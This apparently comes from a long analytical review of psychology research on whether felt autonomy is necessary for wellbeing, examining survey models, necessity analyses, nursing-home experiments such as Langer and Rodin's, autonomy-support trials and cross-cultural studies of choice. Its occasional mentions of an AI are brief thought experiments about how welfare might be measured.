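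*Why Autonomy Is Needed to Truly Live a Fulfilled Life?*, an unsigned summary of the study, explains that the statistical model allowed for two habits that distort survey answers: rating everything favourably (halo bias) and choosing the same answer throughout (careless responding). The model also included personality traits such as extraversion and emotional stability. It treated the answers as imperfect signs of an underlying feeling or need, which reduces the effect of random error. This matters because if a survey measures feelings badly, some of their influence can look like an influence of autonomy.

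The model then divided each need's link with life satisfaction into a part that runs through feelings and a direct part. As a made-up example, suppose each extra point of competence goes with 0.5 points more good feeling, and each point of good feeling goes with 0.6 points more life satisfaction. The part of competence's link that runs through feelings is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If competence's total link is also 0.30, the direct part is zero. If autonomy's total link is 0.45 and feelings again account for 0.30, its direct part is 0.15.

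Only autonomy had a consistent direct link with life satisfaction in both samples. Competence had a small link in the second sample but not the first, and relatedness had a negligible link at most. The result for autonomy was the same with or without the corrections for personality and response habits.

People who felt freer rated their lives higher than others who felt just as good. Payne and Schimmack found that autonomy adds something to what emotions explain. That could be true even if the addition were small, so it does not show that autonomy matters more than feelings. Simon Fraser University's press release *Feeling good, feeling free* (2026) goes further, calling autonomy "a better indicator of life satisfaction" than emotions. ScienceAlert notes that feelings explained a substantial part of people's judgements.

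Payne's interpretation is that people evaluating their lives consider whether they are free as well as whether they feel good. That is plausible, but nobody asked the participants how they reached their ratings. The direct link could also come from feelings the survey didn't measure. Someone who feels trapped may not report being sad or afraid, and if the survey didn't ask about the emotions she does feel, their effect on her rating will be counted as an effect of autonomy.

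According to Simon Fraser University, Payne also warns that programmes which improve people's feelings but restrict their choices could leave them judging their lives worse overall. The study did not test any such programme, or what happens when people don't notice the restriction. The woman whose machine secretly steers her would report good feelings and a sense of choice, so the model would predict high life satisfaction for her too.

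The results for competence and relatedness are compatible with older research on employees, although the two may seem to clash. *A Review of Self-Determination Theory's Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (Van den Broeck, Ferris and colleagues, 2016) pooled 99 studies to test whether each need predicts outcomes such as wellbeing once the other two are in the model. In general each did, although some of the contributions were too small to matter in practice. Relatedness was the strongest predictor of life satisfaction. But the review compared the needs with one another and did not hold feelings constant, so relatedness could matter more than autonomy for life satisfaction and still matter only because of how it makes people feel.

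### Moments of daily life

A four-week summary can miss a lot, since people forget most of what they felt. In *How experiencing autonomy contributes to a good life*, Kukita, Nakamura and Csikszentmihalyi (2022) used experience sampling to record feelings as they happened. For a week, a phone app signalled 68 people six times a day at random. Each time, they rated their mood, how engaged they were and how meaningful the activity was, all from 1 to 7. They also chose one of four reasons for doing it: having nothing else to do, having to do it, having to but also wanting to, and simply wanting to. Kukita and colleagues scored these reasons from 1 to 4, from least to most autonomous, and analysed 2,575 responses.

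Mood rose steadily with autonomy, while engagement and meaning rose at first and then levelled off. The coefficients imply these changes for someone at work:

| Change in the reason for working | Mood | Engagement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "nothing else to do" to "I had to" | +0.36 | +1.05 | +1.56 |
| From "I had to" to "had to and wanted to" | +0.36 | +0.59 | +0.80 |
| From "had to and wanted to" to "I wanted to" | +0.36 | +0.13 | +0.04 |

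A nurse who both has to and wants to work the night shift would find it about as meaningful as one who only wants to. Marta Bassi and Antonella Delle Fave found something similar among students in 2011, except that the students' involvement dropped at the highest level of autonomy.

This could mean that people need only a moderate amount of autonomy for a meaningful life, or it could result from how the scale treats obligation. In SDT, someone who willingly does what she has to do is fully autonomous, so the top two answers may describe the same amount of autonomy. If so, the benefit of being free from obligations levels off, but SDT never counted that freedom as a need. The scale also rests on the assumption that its steps are equal, which Kukita and colleagues accept nobody has shown.

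Researchers who studied 68 people concluded that why people do something predicts their mood better than what they are doing. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Before the researchers added autonomy to their model, they estimated that mood was 0.64 points higher during play than during rest. Afterwards the estimate was still 0.56, but it was about eight times less precise and so no longer statistically significant. Play may well have its own effect on mood that the sample was too small to detect.

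An AI that aimed only at good feelings would still have a reason to let people do what they want, because doing so steadily lifts their mood. But it would have the same kind of reason to give them good food or sunshine, and it could set autonomy aside whenever something else lifted mood more.

### What a correlation leaves room for

None of these results establishes the strict claim, that wellbeing cannot be high without felt autonomy. A correlation of 0.4 is typical of this research, and it is easy to work out how many exceptions it allows. Suppose both measures follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Among people with below-average autonomy, the share with above-average wellbeing is then

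1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.4, the arcsine is 0.412 radians. Dividing by π gives 0.131, and subtracting that from 0.5 leaves 0.369. So about 37% of people with below-average autonomy have above-average wellbeing, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Even a correlation of 0.9 would leave 14%.

A defender of the strict claim could say that these people have less autonomy than most but still enough. Under the same assumptions, however, about 19% of people two standard deviations below average, who have less autonomy than roughly 39 in 40 people, would still have above-average wellbeing.

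These figures describe people's scores, not their true states. Some of the 37% answered the autonomy questions carelessly or on a bad day. Real data could also depart from the bell curve at the bottom, where a true necessity would show. To find out, researchers have to look at how the best-off people with very low autonomy are doing.

### Looking for the empty corner

Necessary condition analysis tests whether people can have high wellbeing without autonomy. The researcher plots each person as a point, with autonomy running from left to right and wellbeing from bottom to top. If wellbeing requires autonomy, the upper left corner should be empty. The researcher draws a "ceiling" over the highest points and divides the empty area above it by the whole area in which points could fall. The result, called d, is 0 when there is no empty area, and by convention 0.1 is large enough to matter. To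 check whether chance could explain the gap, a computer shuffles the wellbeing scores among the participants thousands of times and counts how often a gap at least as large appears.

Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, applied the method to 550 employees in Germany and 417 in the UK and the United States. They concluded that their results largely support SDT. For autonomy, they report these values of d:

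| Outcome | Germany | UK and US |
|---|---|---|
| Vigour at work | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Life satisfaction, one outlier removed | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Life satisfaction, everyone included | 0.07 (not significant) | 0 |

The two rows for life satisfaction differ by a single person in each sample. In the British and American sample, a d of exactly 0 means that someone with the lowest autonomy score gave their life the highest possible rating. Ding and Kuvaas removed this person because they treat necessity as a rule with a few exceptions. That is reasonable if the person misread the questions. But if the answers were sincere, the person is a counterexample to the strict claim of necessity, and a test of that claim can't exclude them.

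Even without the outliers, the required amounts of autonomy were low. German employees reached the top of the life-satisfaction scale with a work autonomy score of only 2.17 out of 5, about one and a half standard deviations below average. They may have had plenty of autonomy outside work, which the questionnaire did not cover. That would also explain why autonomy at work seemed to limit vigour at work more than satisfaction with life.

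A published comment, *Questionable necessity effects of basic psychological needs at work*, raises a more basic problem. An ordinary correlation by itself leaves fewer points in the upper left corner, and the gaps that Ding and Kuvaas found were not significantly bigger than their correlations would produce. The shuffling test cannot rule this out, because shuffling removes the correlation too.

In the bell-curve example, a sample of 500 with a correlation of 0.4 would include about 11 people who score more than two standard deviations below average in autonomy. The chance that a researcher would find none of them in the top tenth for wellbeing is over 90%, even though autonomy is not necessary for wellbeing in this example.

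Olafsen and Marescaux (2026), in *The bare necessities*, used the same method on three groups of employees: 494 in the United States and UK, 604 in two Norwegian organisations, and 299 Norwegian dental hygienists. They required d to exceed 0.1 with two ways of drawing the ceiling. Felt autonomy met this requirement for only three of seven wellbeing outcomes. It did so for life satisfaction but not for positive feelings, which fits Payne and Schimmack's result. It also did so for work engagement in the US and UK group but not in the Norwegian groups, where fewer people had low autonomy, so a gap was harder to detect.

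Olafsen and Marescaux argue that necessity is distinct from correlation because the two do not always go together. Relatedness, for example, correlated at 0.56 with a sense of purpose and fulfilment at work but did not pass as necessary for it, while it did pass for life satisfaction, with a correlation of only 0.25. However, the lower of its two d values was 0.09 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, so the contrast depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

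Stronger support comes from comparing the three needs with other things people want. *Are self-determination theory's basic psychological needs necessary for employee well-being?* (2025) reports that autonomy, competence and relatedness each passed tests of necessity for five kinds of wellbeing among employees in the United States, the UK and China, while power and status generally did not. But power and status may have failed only because they correlated less with wellbeing. So far, researchers have shown that few people with very little felt autonomy are very well, which a moderate correlation already implies, but not that such people cannot be well.

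### Whether the questions overlap

Another objection is that the autonomy and life-satisfaction questionnaires include statements that mean nearly the same thing. A widely used life-satisfaction scale includes "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", and SDT's main questionnaire includes "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want". Someone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, whether or not autonomy affects life satisfaction. This is a particular problem for Payne and Schimmack's result, because similar wording would produce the kind of direct link they found. Statements about feeling capable or close to friends are less like a judgment of one's whole life, so they would show no such link.

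Self-determination theorists take seriously the problem that measures of need satisfaction and wellbeing can overlap. Van den Broeck and colleagues criticise an older workplace scale because some of its items, such as "I enjoy the challenge my work provides", measure the results of need satisfaction. In *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being*, Martela and Sheldon (2019) counted at least 45 ways in which researchers had measured "eudaimonic" wellbeing, which roughly means living fully as opposed to feeling good. Several of these measures include autonomy, so a study that used one to test whether autonomy is related to wellbeing would partly correlate autonomy with itself.

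Martela and Sheldon's solution is to separate what people pursue and do, whether their needs are met, and their subjective wellbeing, meaning their feelings and life satisfaction. In their model, activities satisfy needs, and satisfied needs then raise subjective wellbeing. This removes the circularity from studies that use the mixed scales, but the statements used to measure needs and wellbeing can still be similar. Outcomes with quite different content are more helpful. Among Olafsen and Marescaux's dental hygienists, those who felt more autonomous at work reported fewer headaches, dizzy spells and similar complaints, with a correlation of −0.28. Headaches are quite unlike a lack of freedom, so similar wording probably doesn't fully explain the link.

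Martela and Sheldon also count need satisfaction as a part of wellbeing, not just a cause of it. That gives a third possible measure of welfare, besides feelings and life satisfaction. An AI that adopted this measure would have to care about felt autonomy, but only because welfare was defined to include it. The AI would no longer need evidence that autonomy improves people's lives, and someone who thinks only feelings matter would have no reason to accept the definition.

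### Which way the cause runs

Payne and Schimmack asked all their questions at one time, so their data cannot show what causes what. People who are satisfied with their lives may come to see them as freely chosen. A man who is pleased with his career may remember it as his own decision, even if he drifted into it.

The finding that competence and relatedness work through feelings has the same weakness. It rests on the assumption that feeling capable lifts people's mood, which makes them more satisfied with their lives. But the data would look the same if a good mood made people both feel more capable and rate their lives higher. In that case, helping someone become more competent would not raise her life satisfaction.

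Asking people twice helps a little. Olafsen and Marescaux followed up 167 of the dental hygienists after six months, and those who had felt more autonomous at the start were more engaged in their work at the end, with a correlation of 0.43. But engagement hardly changed in that time, and the hygienists who felt more autonomous were already more engaged at the start. A lasting difference in temperament or a better dental practice could explain both the feeling of autonomy and the engagement. Experiments can rule this out by randomly giving some people more say than others.

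## Nursing-home experiments and later trials

Staff in a nursing home decide much of what residents do, so researchers can give some residents more say and see what changes. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tried this in 1973 at a home in Hamden, Connecticut. They suspected that some of the residents' frailty came from having almost nothing to decide and might therefore be reversible. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), nearly every introductory psychology course in the United States teaches their report, *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976).

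### Two floors in Connecticut

Langer and Rodin picked two floors with similar residents and assigned the treatments to them at random. The home's administrator then called a meeting on each floor. At the fourth-floor meeting, the administrator told the 47 participants that they were responsible for themselves, reminded them that they could decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time, and offered each of them a plant to look after. They could also choose which of two evenings to see a film the following week, or not go at all.

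The 44 participants on the second floor heard that the staff were responsible for them and wanted them to be comfortable. They got plants too, but the nurses watered them. They could also see the film, but the staff chose the evening. A few days later the administrator visited residents on both floors and repeated the message for their floor.

Langer and Rodin took measurements a week before the meetings and three weeks after. Residents answered questions about their mood and activity, and nurses who did not know the hypothesis rated how alert and sociable the residents were. The researchers also recorded who came to the film and who entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar.

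Residents on the fourth floor did better on alertness, activity and general wellbeing. On the combined ratings, 93% of them had improved, compared with 21% on the second floor. More fourth-floor residents went to the film, and ten entered the jelly-bean contest, compared with one from the second floor.

Residents' own reports of happiness changed much less. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* reports that average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The gap between the floors, a third of a point at the start, therefore grew by about half a point. Only 45 people, about half of the participants, answered this question. The nurses' ratings cover more of the residents and show a bigger effect, but the nurses worked on the floors they were rating, and those on the second floor were watering the plants.

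### Deaths at eighteen months

Rodin and Langer followed up 18 months later. Nurses still gave the fourth-floor group better ratings. Seven of its 47 members had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%). Over the 18 months before the experiment, the home's overall death rate had been 25%. The study became famous for the idea that looking after a plant could halve an old person's risk of dying.

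The statistics behind that idea were wrong. Rodin and Langer had reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference in deaths. A z-score measures how far a result is from what would be expected if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually want at least 1.96. In 1978 the journal printed a correction that lowered the figure to 1.73 and called for "a more cautious interpretation". Hall estimates in *Hotels and houseplants* that other publications have cited the original paper more than 900 times and the correction perhaps three times.

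The psychologist Christopher Green (2014) ran a more common test on the same deaths, and the result was also not statistically significant. If both floors had had the same death rate, about ten people would have died on each, so the difference depends on about three residents per floor. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates runs from 2 percentage points lower on the second floor to 32 points lower on the fourth.

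Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality. This goes too far, because such a wide interval is compatible with a large benefit as well as with none. James Coyne, a psychologist who has criticised much of Langer's later work, calls any effect on mortality in so small a study "likely spurious", which fits the data better.

These calculations also treat the 91 residents as if each had been randomly assigned to a condition, but the experiment randomly assigned two whole floors. A kinder head nurse on the fourth floor or a bad winter of flu on the second could have produced the same figures. Hall suggests that fitter people may have lived higher up. Langer and Rodin chose the floors for their similarity, which makes that less likely, but with only one floor in each condition, nobody can rule it out.

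Later research on perceived control and survival is mixed. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for 12 years and found that people who felt more in control were less likely to die, even after the researchers adjusted for age and other differences. But people who are becoming ill also lose control over their lives, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove this effect. *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* studied very old people and found that believing they controlled their own lives did not predict survival. It even found hints that fatalism protected them, perhaps because little was still within their power.

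### A changed message and a changed situation

Residents of the two floors differed very little in actual control. Everyone got a plant and could see the film. The definite differences were that fourth-floor residents watered their own plants and chose which evening to attend. They gained no new say over their medication or over whether they lived in the home. The main difference was how the administrator described their position to them.

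Small choices may still matter a great deal to people who have few. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collected what residents in earlier studies had told interviewers about autonomy. Many talked about making their own bed, arranging their own closet or deciding what to eat. One said that when she asked to go to the toilet, staff told her she had been "a couple of hours ago".

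The residents' improvement has at least two possible explanations. The speech may have been enough by itself, because it led residents to see themselves as people who make decisions. That would suggest that felt autonomy can improve wellbeing with hardly any change in actual autonomy. Or the plant and the choice of film night may have made the difference, because they gave residents real control over something. Langer and Rodin could have tested these explanations separately with two more floors, one that heard only the speech and one that got only the plant and the choice of night. Even if the speech alone caused the improvement, it did not simulate autonomy, because the administrator was describing choices that residents really had.

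It is also unclear whether the fourth-floor residents felt more in control. When Langer and Rodin asked them, the answers showed no clear difference between the floors, and more than a fifth of the residents said they did not understand what the researchers meant by control. Supporters of self-determination theory can reasonably count the study as evidence that something about choice and responsibility helps, but it did not measure felt autonomy as the theory defines it, the need they say explains the result.

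Some homes have since changed residents' circumstances much more. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, which cites Langer and Rodin's work as having shown health benefits, describes an American facility that let residents decide when to get up and have breakfast. In another case, adverse health events fell after managers made the building and its routines more like a home. These reforms gave residents real control over their days, but they also changed a lot else at once, so the drop in adverse health events could have many causes.

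### The student visitors

In 1976 Richard Schulz published an experiment that came closer to isolating the effect of control. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups of about ten. Undergraduates visited three of the groups for two months, with different visiting arrangements for each group.

| Group | Visits from a student | Knew when the student would come | Decided when and for how long |
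|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random | Yes | No | No |
| No visits | No | – | – |

Schulz matched the visits so that the second and third groups got about as much company as the first group had chosen. By the end, residents in the control and prediction groups did better than the other two groups on measures of health, mood and activity. But those who controlled the visits did no better than those who only knew when to expect them.

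The random group had as much company as the others but fared about as badly as the people nobody visited, so attention cannot be the whole explanation. This comparison is an advantage over Langer and Rodin's design, in which the fourth-floor residents may simply have received more encouragement.

Schulz's result gives less support to the view that people need control. A resident who knows that a student is coming on Tuesday at three can look forward to the visit, and that alone may have helped her. She can also take her nap earlier and put on a better dress, so knowing the schedule gives her some control over the rest of her day, though not over the visit. Schulz's design cannot distinguish these explanations. It also cannot show that control over the visits had no benefit beyond that of predicting them, because an experiment with ten people in each group has only about a 40% chance of detecting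 even a large difference (0.8 standard deviations).

### After the visits ended

The students stopped visiting when the study ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months later. They reported in 1978 that the residents who had benefited from controlling or predicting the visits had declined sharply in health and in what they called zest for life. Those who had received random visits or none had stayed about the same.

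The first two groups had lost a pleasant event they could count on, which the random group had never had. Missing the students can't fully explain their decline, since the random group also lost its visitors and did not decline. Schulz and Hanusa also compared their results with the lasting benefits that Rodin and Langer had reported. The administrator's speech encouraged residents to see themselves as capable of running their own lives, and they could go on believing that after the researchers left, whereas residents who controlled a student's visits lost that control when the visits ended.

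If that is right, how people get control matters as well as how much of it they have. Control that depends on someone else's continued cooperation may help people while it lasts but harm them when it ends. Schulz and Hanusa pointed out that this raises an ethical problem for researchers, who may improve frail people's lives for two months and then leave. A hospital that gave patients a say in their treatment as a pilot scheme would face the same problem, as would an AI that let people run their own affairs for a while and then took over again.

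The evidence for this is weak, however. The groups were tiny and lost members over three and a half years, so a few people who happened to fall ill could have produced the whole pattern. The groups that had improved most also had the most room to decline. And these residents knew that the visits had stopped, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if they had lost control without noticing.

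Few researchers have tried to repeat either experiment on a larger scale. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* adapted Langer and Rodin's procedure for two groups of 14. In 2008 the protocol for a new trial, *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, noted that no earlier study had tried to raise residents' perceived autonomy through programmes built around each person's wishes. Bradshaw and colleagues searched the literature on autonomy in aged care and found two randomised trials, which were too few and too different to combine. One reduced residents' anxiety and the other increased physical activity.

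### Training people to support autonomy

Most of the causal evidence now comes from trials outside nursing homes, in which researchers train people in authority, such as teachers, doctors or coaches, to support autonomy. The training typically extends to word choice, for example avoiding "you must". The researchers then compare the trainees' pupils or patients with those of untrained colleagues.

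Yu-Lan Su and Johnmarshall Reeve pooled results from 19 of these courses in 2011 and found that participants became more supportive of autonomy. In 2021 Reeve and Sung Hyeon Cheon reviewed 51 interventions with teachers and reported benefits for pupils too, including greater need satisfaction and wellbeing.

The broadest evidence on health comes from a 2021 analysis by Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues, which pooled 73 experimental studies of programmes based on self-determination theory. Many of the programmes tried to help people exercise, eat better or manage an illness. By the end, they had produced small average improvements in psychological health, physical health and health behaviour. The improvement in behaviour persisted at later follow-ups. Results varied widely between studies, and behaviour improved more where people reported larger increases in support and autonomous motivation.

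This evidence is much stronger than that from the nursing-home studies. It comes from thousands of people and many research teams, and the comparison groups make it hard to argue that cheerful people simply feel freer. It supports the claim that treating people as the theory recommends improves their wellbeing a little. It only indirectly supports the narrower claim that feeling autonomous improves wellbeing, because the programmes changed many things besides how autonomous people felt. Fiona Gillison and colleagues, who pooled studies of similar health programmes in 2019, could not isolate the contribution of any single technique.

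A small average effect also fits badly with the comparison between autonomy and food. The effect may be small because most participants already had a fair amount of autonomy, but a defender of the strict claim would have to show this by testing the programmes on people with very little. Such people are easiest to find in nursing homes, where there have been only two randomised trials.

### The correlational background

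Far more people have taken part in surveys of autonomy support than in trials of it. Slemp, Field and colleagues (2024), in *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs and Their Relations With Motivation, Well-Being*, pooled 881 samples with 443,556 participants. People who said that a parent, teacher, manager or friend supported their needs also tended to report greater wellbeing. For parents, *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (2024) found a correlation of 0.30 between autonomy support and children's wellbeing, in data on 126,423 people. The correlation fell to 0.26 when the researchers controlled for parents' use of psychological pressure. In aged care, Bradshaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between autonomy and wellbeing.

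In these surveys too, wellbeing could affect how much autonomy people are given. Parents have less reason to control a happy, easy-going child, and nurses may let a resident decide more when she is healthy enough to carry out her decisions. The surveys are mainly useful for showing that the pattern in the trials also appears outside the few settings where researchers have run them. The parenting results, for example, held across regions, for boys and girls, and at different stages of childhood.

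The aged-care correlation also reflects more than autonomy, because Bradshaw and colleagues counted satisfaction of all three basic needs as an experience of autonomy. A resident who felt close to the nurses could therefore have raised the correlation even if the nurses made all her decisions.

### Whether kindness explains it

Taking a person's view seriously supports her autonomy, but it is also kind. Slemp and colleagues found that people who receive one kind of support usually receive the others too. Autonomy support correlated at 0.67 with support for competence, such as clear feedback, and at 0.68 with support for relatedness, such as warmth and interest.

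They then estimated how strongly each sort of support goes with the satisfaction of each need when the other two stay the same. These are the standardised coefficients, where 0 means that a kind of support adds nothing:

| | Felt autonomy | Felt competence | Felt relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Competence support | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Relatedness support | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

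Each kind of support correlates mainly with satisfaction of the need it targets, which suggests that autonomy support is more than kindness. But warmth also correlates with feeling autonomous, even among people who get the same amount of autonomy support. If warmth causes that feeling, a friendly nurse could make residents feel freer without letting them make any more decisions. The data are self-ratings, so halo bias could also explain the pattern.

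Competence is just as hard to separate from autonomy in the experiments. A resident who keeps a plant alive can see that she is still able to look after something, and a study that adapted Langer and Rodin's procedure for 28 residents used perceived competence and self-esteem as its outcomes. Schulz's residents could have felt competent at arranging visits. In health programmes, counsellors who ask patients what they want usually also teach them how to achieve it.

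Researchers could separate these influences by giving every resident the same time with equally friendly staff and the same help with tasks, and randomly varying only whether the resident's decisions take effect. Another group could be led to believe that their decisions take effect when staff have already decided. Few ethics committees would allow this deception in a nursing home, but psychologists have done something similar in the laboratory by making participants think they could control shocks or noise when they could not.

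## Choices made by someone the person trusts

In 1999 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper tested whether choosing for oneself motivates everyone, or mainly people from cultures that prize independence. They misled children about who had chosen their tasks. Some of the children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen, and critics of self-determination theory have cited the result ever since.

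### Iyengar and Lepper's experiments

Iyengar describes the first experiment in her TED talk *The art of choosing*. It took place in Japantown, San Francisco, with European American and Asian American children aged seven to nine. An adult, Miss Smith, showed the children six piles of anagram puzzles. One group picked a pile and a marker. Miss Smith told a second group which pile and marker to use, and a third group heard that their mothers had chosen for them.

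The European American children solved two and a half times as many anagrams when they chose for themselves as when Miss Smith or their mothers supposedly chose. Some were visibly embarrassed that anyone had consulted their mothers. The Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen, second best when they chose for themselves, and worst when Miss Smith chose. One girl, Natsumi, tugged at Miss Smith's skirt and asked her to tell Natsumi's mother that she had done as her mother said.

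The mothers had not actually chosen anything, so the instruction Natsumi was proud of following did not come from her mother. The experimenters gave the second and third groups the same puzzles and markers that children in the first group had picked, so the groups differed only in what the children believed about who had chosen their puzzles and markers.

Hernandez and Iyengar (2001), in *What Drives Whom?*, describe a second experiment, in which ten- and eleven-year-olds played a computer maths game. The choices were trivial, such as which icon to use as a game piece. Some children made these choices themselves, while others heard that their classmates or younger children at a rival school had made them. Asian American children learned most when they thought their classmates had chosen, and least when they thought the rival school had. European American children learned most when they chose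 for themselves.

Even the Asian American children did better when they chose for themselves than when a stranger chose, so their own choice mattered to them. The experiments also measured motivation, performance and learning in a short task, not wellbeing, and a child can work hard to please her mother and be unhappy doing it.

### Two readings

Hernandez and Iyengar apply Markus and Kitayama's contrast between Americans and Asians to motivation. They think that people who see themselves as separate individuals are motivated by what they start themselves, and people who see themselves as part of a group by what the group starts. It therefore matters to a child who sees herself as part of a group whether she regards the person choosing for her "as a benevolent agent or as an outsider".

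Markus and Schwartz go further and deny that everyone aspires to choice as educated and affluent Westerners understand it. They count working-class Westerners among the exceptions. In *When choice does not equal freedom*, Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2011) found that working-class Americans linked choice less with freedom, and more with difficulty, than middle-class Americans did. Working-class observers preferred a shirt that a woman had accepted from someone else to one she had chosen for herself. Iyengar is more cautious. She says in her talk that all humans share a basic need for choice but don't all see choice in the same places.

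Self-determination theorists answer that Iyengar and Lepper varied who made the choice, while autonomy depends on whether a person endorses what they are doing. Deci and Ryan argued in 2000 that closeness to someone helps people internalise that person's requests. This would explain why Asian American children did well on tasks they were told their mothers had chosen and badly on tasks chosen by the experimenter, Miss Smith.

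Closeness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the European American children were presumably fond of their mothers too, and they did as badly when their mothers chose for them as when Miss Smith did. The reply also depends on the children having understood the same act differently, some as interference and others as care. This is consistent with SDT, which already holds that events affect motivation through what they mean to the person. But accepting this explanation means accepting a good part of what the cultural psychologists were arguing.

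### Closeness to the chooser

If the reply is right, a mother's choice should motivate children who feel close to her and put off children who don't, even within one culture. Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, tested this with Chinese schoolchildren in Hong Kong.

The first study covered 56 children taking after-school courses. Some had picked the course themselves, and others said their mothers had picked it. In the second study, 58 children did a word-search puzzle on one of three themes. One class chose the theme, and the other was falsely told that the experimenter had telephoned their mothers and that their mothers had chosen it. The third study repeated this with 48 children, using their homeroom teachers in place of their mothers.

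The table shows how strongly choosing for oneself was associated with motivation, measured by how much the children said they liked the activity and found it interesting. In the first study, they also rated how willing they were to attend. The figures are standardised, and 0 means it made no difference who chose.

| Chooser, if not the child | Children distant from the chooser | Average closeness | Children close to the chooser |
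|---|---|---|---|
| Mother (real courses) | 0.45 | 0.18 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Mother (puzzle) | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Teacher (puzzle) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.10 (not significant) |

The pattern matches the reply's prediction. It also counts against the idea that personal choice matters little to Chinese children, since in both puzzle studies children of average closeness were more motivated when they chose for themselves.

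The children's performance does not fit so well. Those who chose their own puzzle found more words than those who didn't, about 16 against 13.5 in the second study and 17 against 13 in the third, and this advantage did not reliably depend on how close they were to the mother or teacher. If the close children had fully accepted the choice as their own, one would expect them to do as well as if they had made it themselves.

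One possible reason is that the motivation question named the chooser. Children rated how much they liked the puzzle "chosen by your mother", and a child who loves her mother may not want to say she dislikes it. Loyalty can affect a rating more easily than it can affect the number of words a child finds. Another possibility is that children who chose for themselves got a theme they knew more about. Each condition also had only one class, so the gap in performance could be a difference between the two classes, though that would not easily explain why closeness mattered for motivation in both puzzle studies.

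Bao and Lam acknowledge that they inferred internalisation in these three studies rather than measuring it. Their fourth study measured autonomy by asking 99 children why they did their schoolwork. Fun and personal importance raised the score, while the wish to look clever and the teacher's monitoring lowered it. Children with higher scores said they tried harder in class, and this was equally true whether or not they were close to their teacher. That supports the claim that autonomy and choice are different. But no one made choices for the children in this study, so it cannot show that children in the earlier studies felt autonomous when someone close to them chose for them.

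*The Chinese Classroom Paradox* compared how Chinese and American children saw the same controlling behaviour by teachers. In both countries, children who felt close to their teacher saw the behaviour as less controlling, and internalisation statistically accounted for at least part of the link between closeness and motivation. The direction of causation is still uncertain, because accepting a teacher's rules may lead a child to like the teacher.

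### Duty in India

Most adults encounter other people's wishes as obligations. In 2011, Joan Miller, Rekha Das and Sharmista Chakravarthy asked Americans and Indians about helping friends and relatives. Americans associated helping with less satisfaction and less sense of choice when others strongly expected it. Among Indians, the expectation made little difference to either. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, a later overview of this research, reports that Indians associate high satisfaction both with acting autonomously and with doing what others expect.

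Critics can point out that social expectations did not reduce the Indians' satisfaction, although a Western view of freedom would suggest that they should. But the Indians also felt that they were choosing to do their duty, which is how SDT describes a well-internalised obligation. This study gives SDT's reply the best support of any in the dispute, because the researchers asked people about their sense of choice instead of inferring it from how content they were.

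*What counts as a choice?* (2010) found that Indians were more inclined to describe an action as a choice when it involved responding to someone else. An Indian who says she chose to look after her father-in-law may mean that she acted as a good person should, not that she could have done otherwise. If so, people in the two countries may mean somewhat different things by "choice", and SDT researchers cannot take their answers entirely at face value.

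Tripathi (2018) found that Indians, far more than Americans, preferred to motivate workers with a message about obligations rather than one about personal choice. This counts against the common advice that managers everywhere should appeal to autonomy. It is weaker evidence about whether people need autonomy, because they can prefer an appeal to duty and still do better when they endorse the duty.

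### What would count against the reply

The reply can become circular. If the Korean daughter thrives in the family business, a self-determination theorist can say that she has internalised her family's wishes, and if she is miserable, that she has not. A theorist who judges internalisation only by how she is doing will never find a counterexample.

Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by measuring endorsement separately from wellbeing, as Chirkov and colleagues did in their four-country survey. That survey questioned people only once. A better test would follow people for several years in a culture that values obedience, using measures that people there understand. If daughters who gave in under pressure did as well as those who were convinced, that would be strong evidence against a universal need for autonomy.

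In Iyengar and Lepper's study, the Asian American children did better when their mothers chose for them than when they chose for themselves. Endorsement can explain why a mother's choice would work as well as the child's own, but not why it would work better. A plausible explanation is that pleasing their mothers also met the children's need for relatedness. Researchers could test this by measuring the children's sense of autonomy and relatedness before they start work. If mothers' choices still led to better performance among children who reported the same autonomy and closeness, something outside the theory would have to be responsible.

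The reply defends the claim that everyone needs autonomy by separating autonomy from choosing. The drawback, even if the reply is right, is that this need could then be met in a life where someone else makes every important decision, provided that the person is glad of it.

### Comfort from someone in charge

People also defer to authorities they have never met. According to the theory of compensatory control, which Aaron Kay and colleagues developed in the late 2000s, people who feel little control over their own lives believe more firmly in an outside power that keeps order, such as God or the government, because this belief protects them from the thought that events are random. In one of Kay's experiments, people who had just recalled something they could not control expressed more belief in God when asked about God as a controller of events, but not when asked about God as a creator.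 In 2018, however, Suzanne Hoogeveen, Kay and others repeated the experiment with American and Dutch participants and found no such increase.

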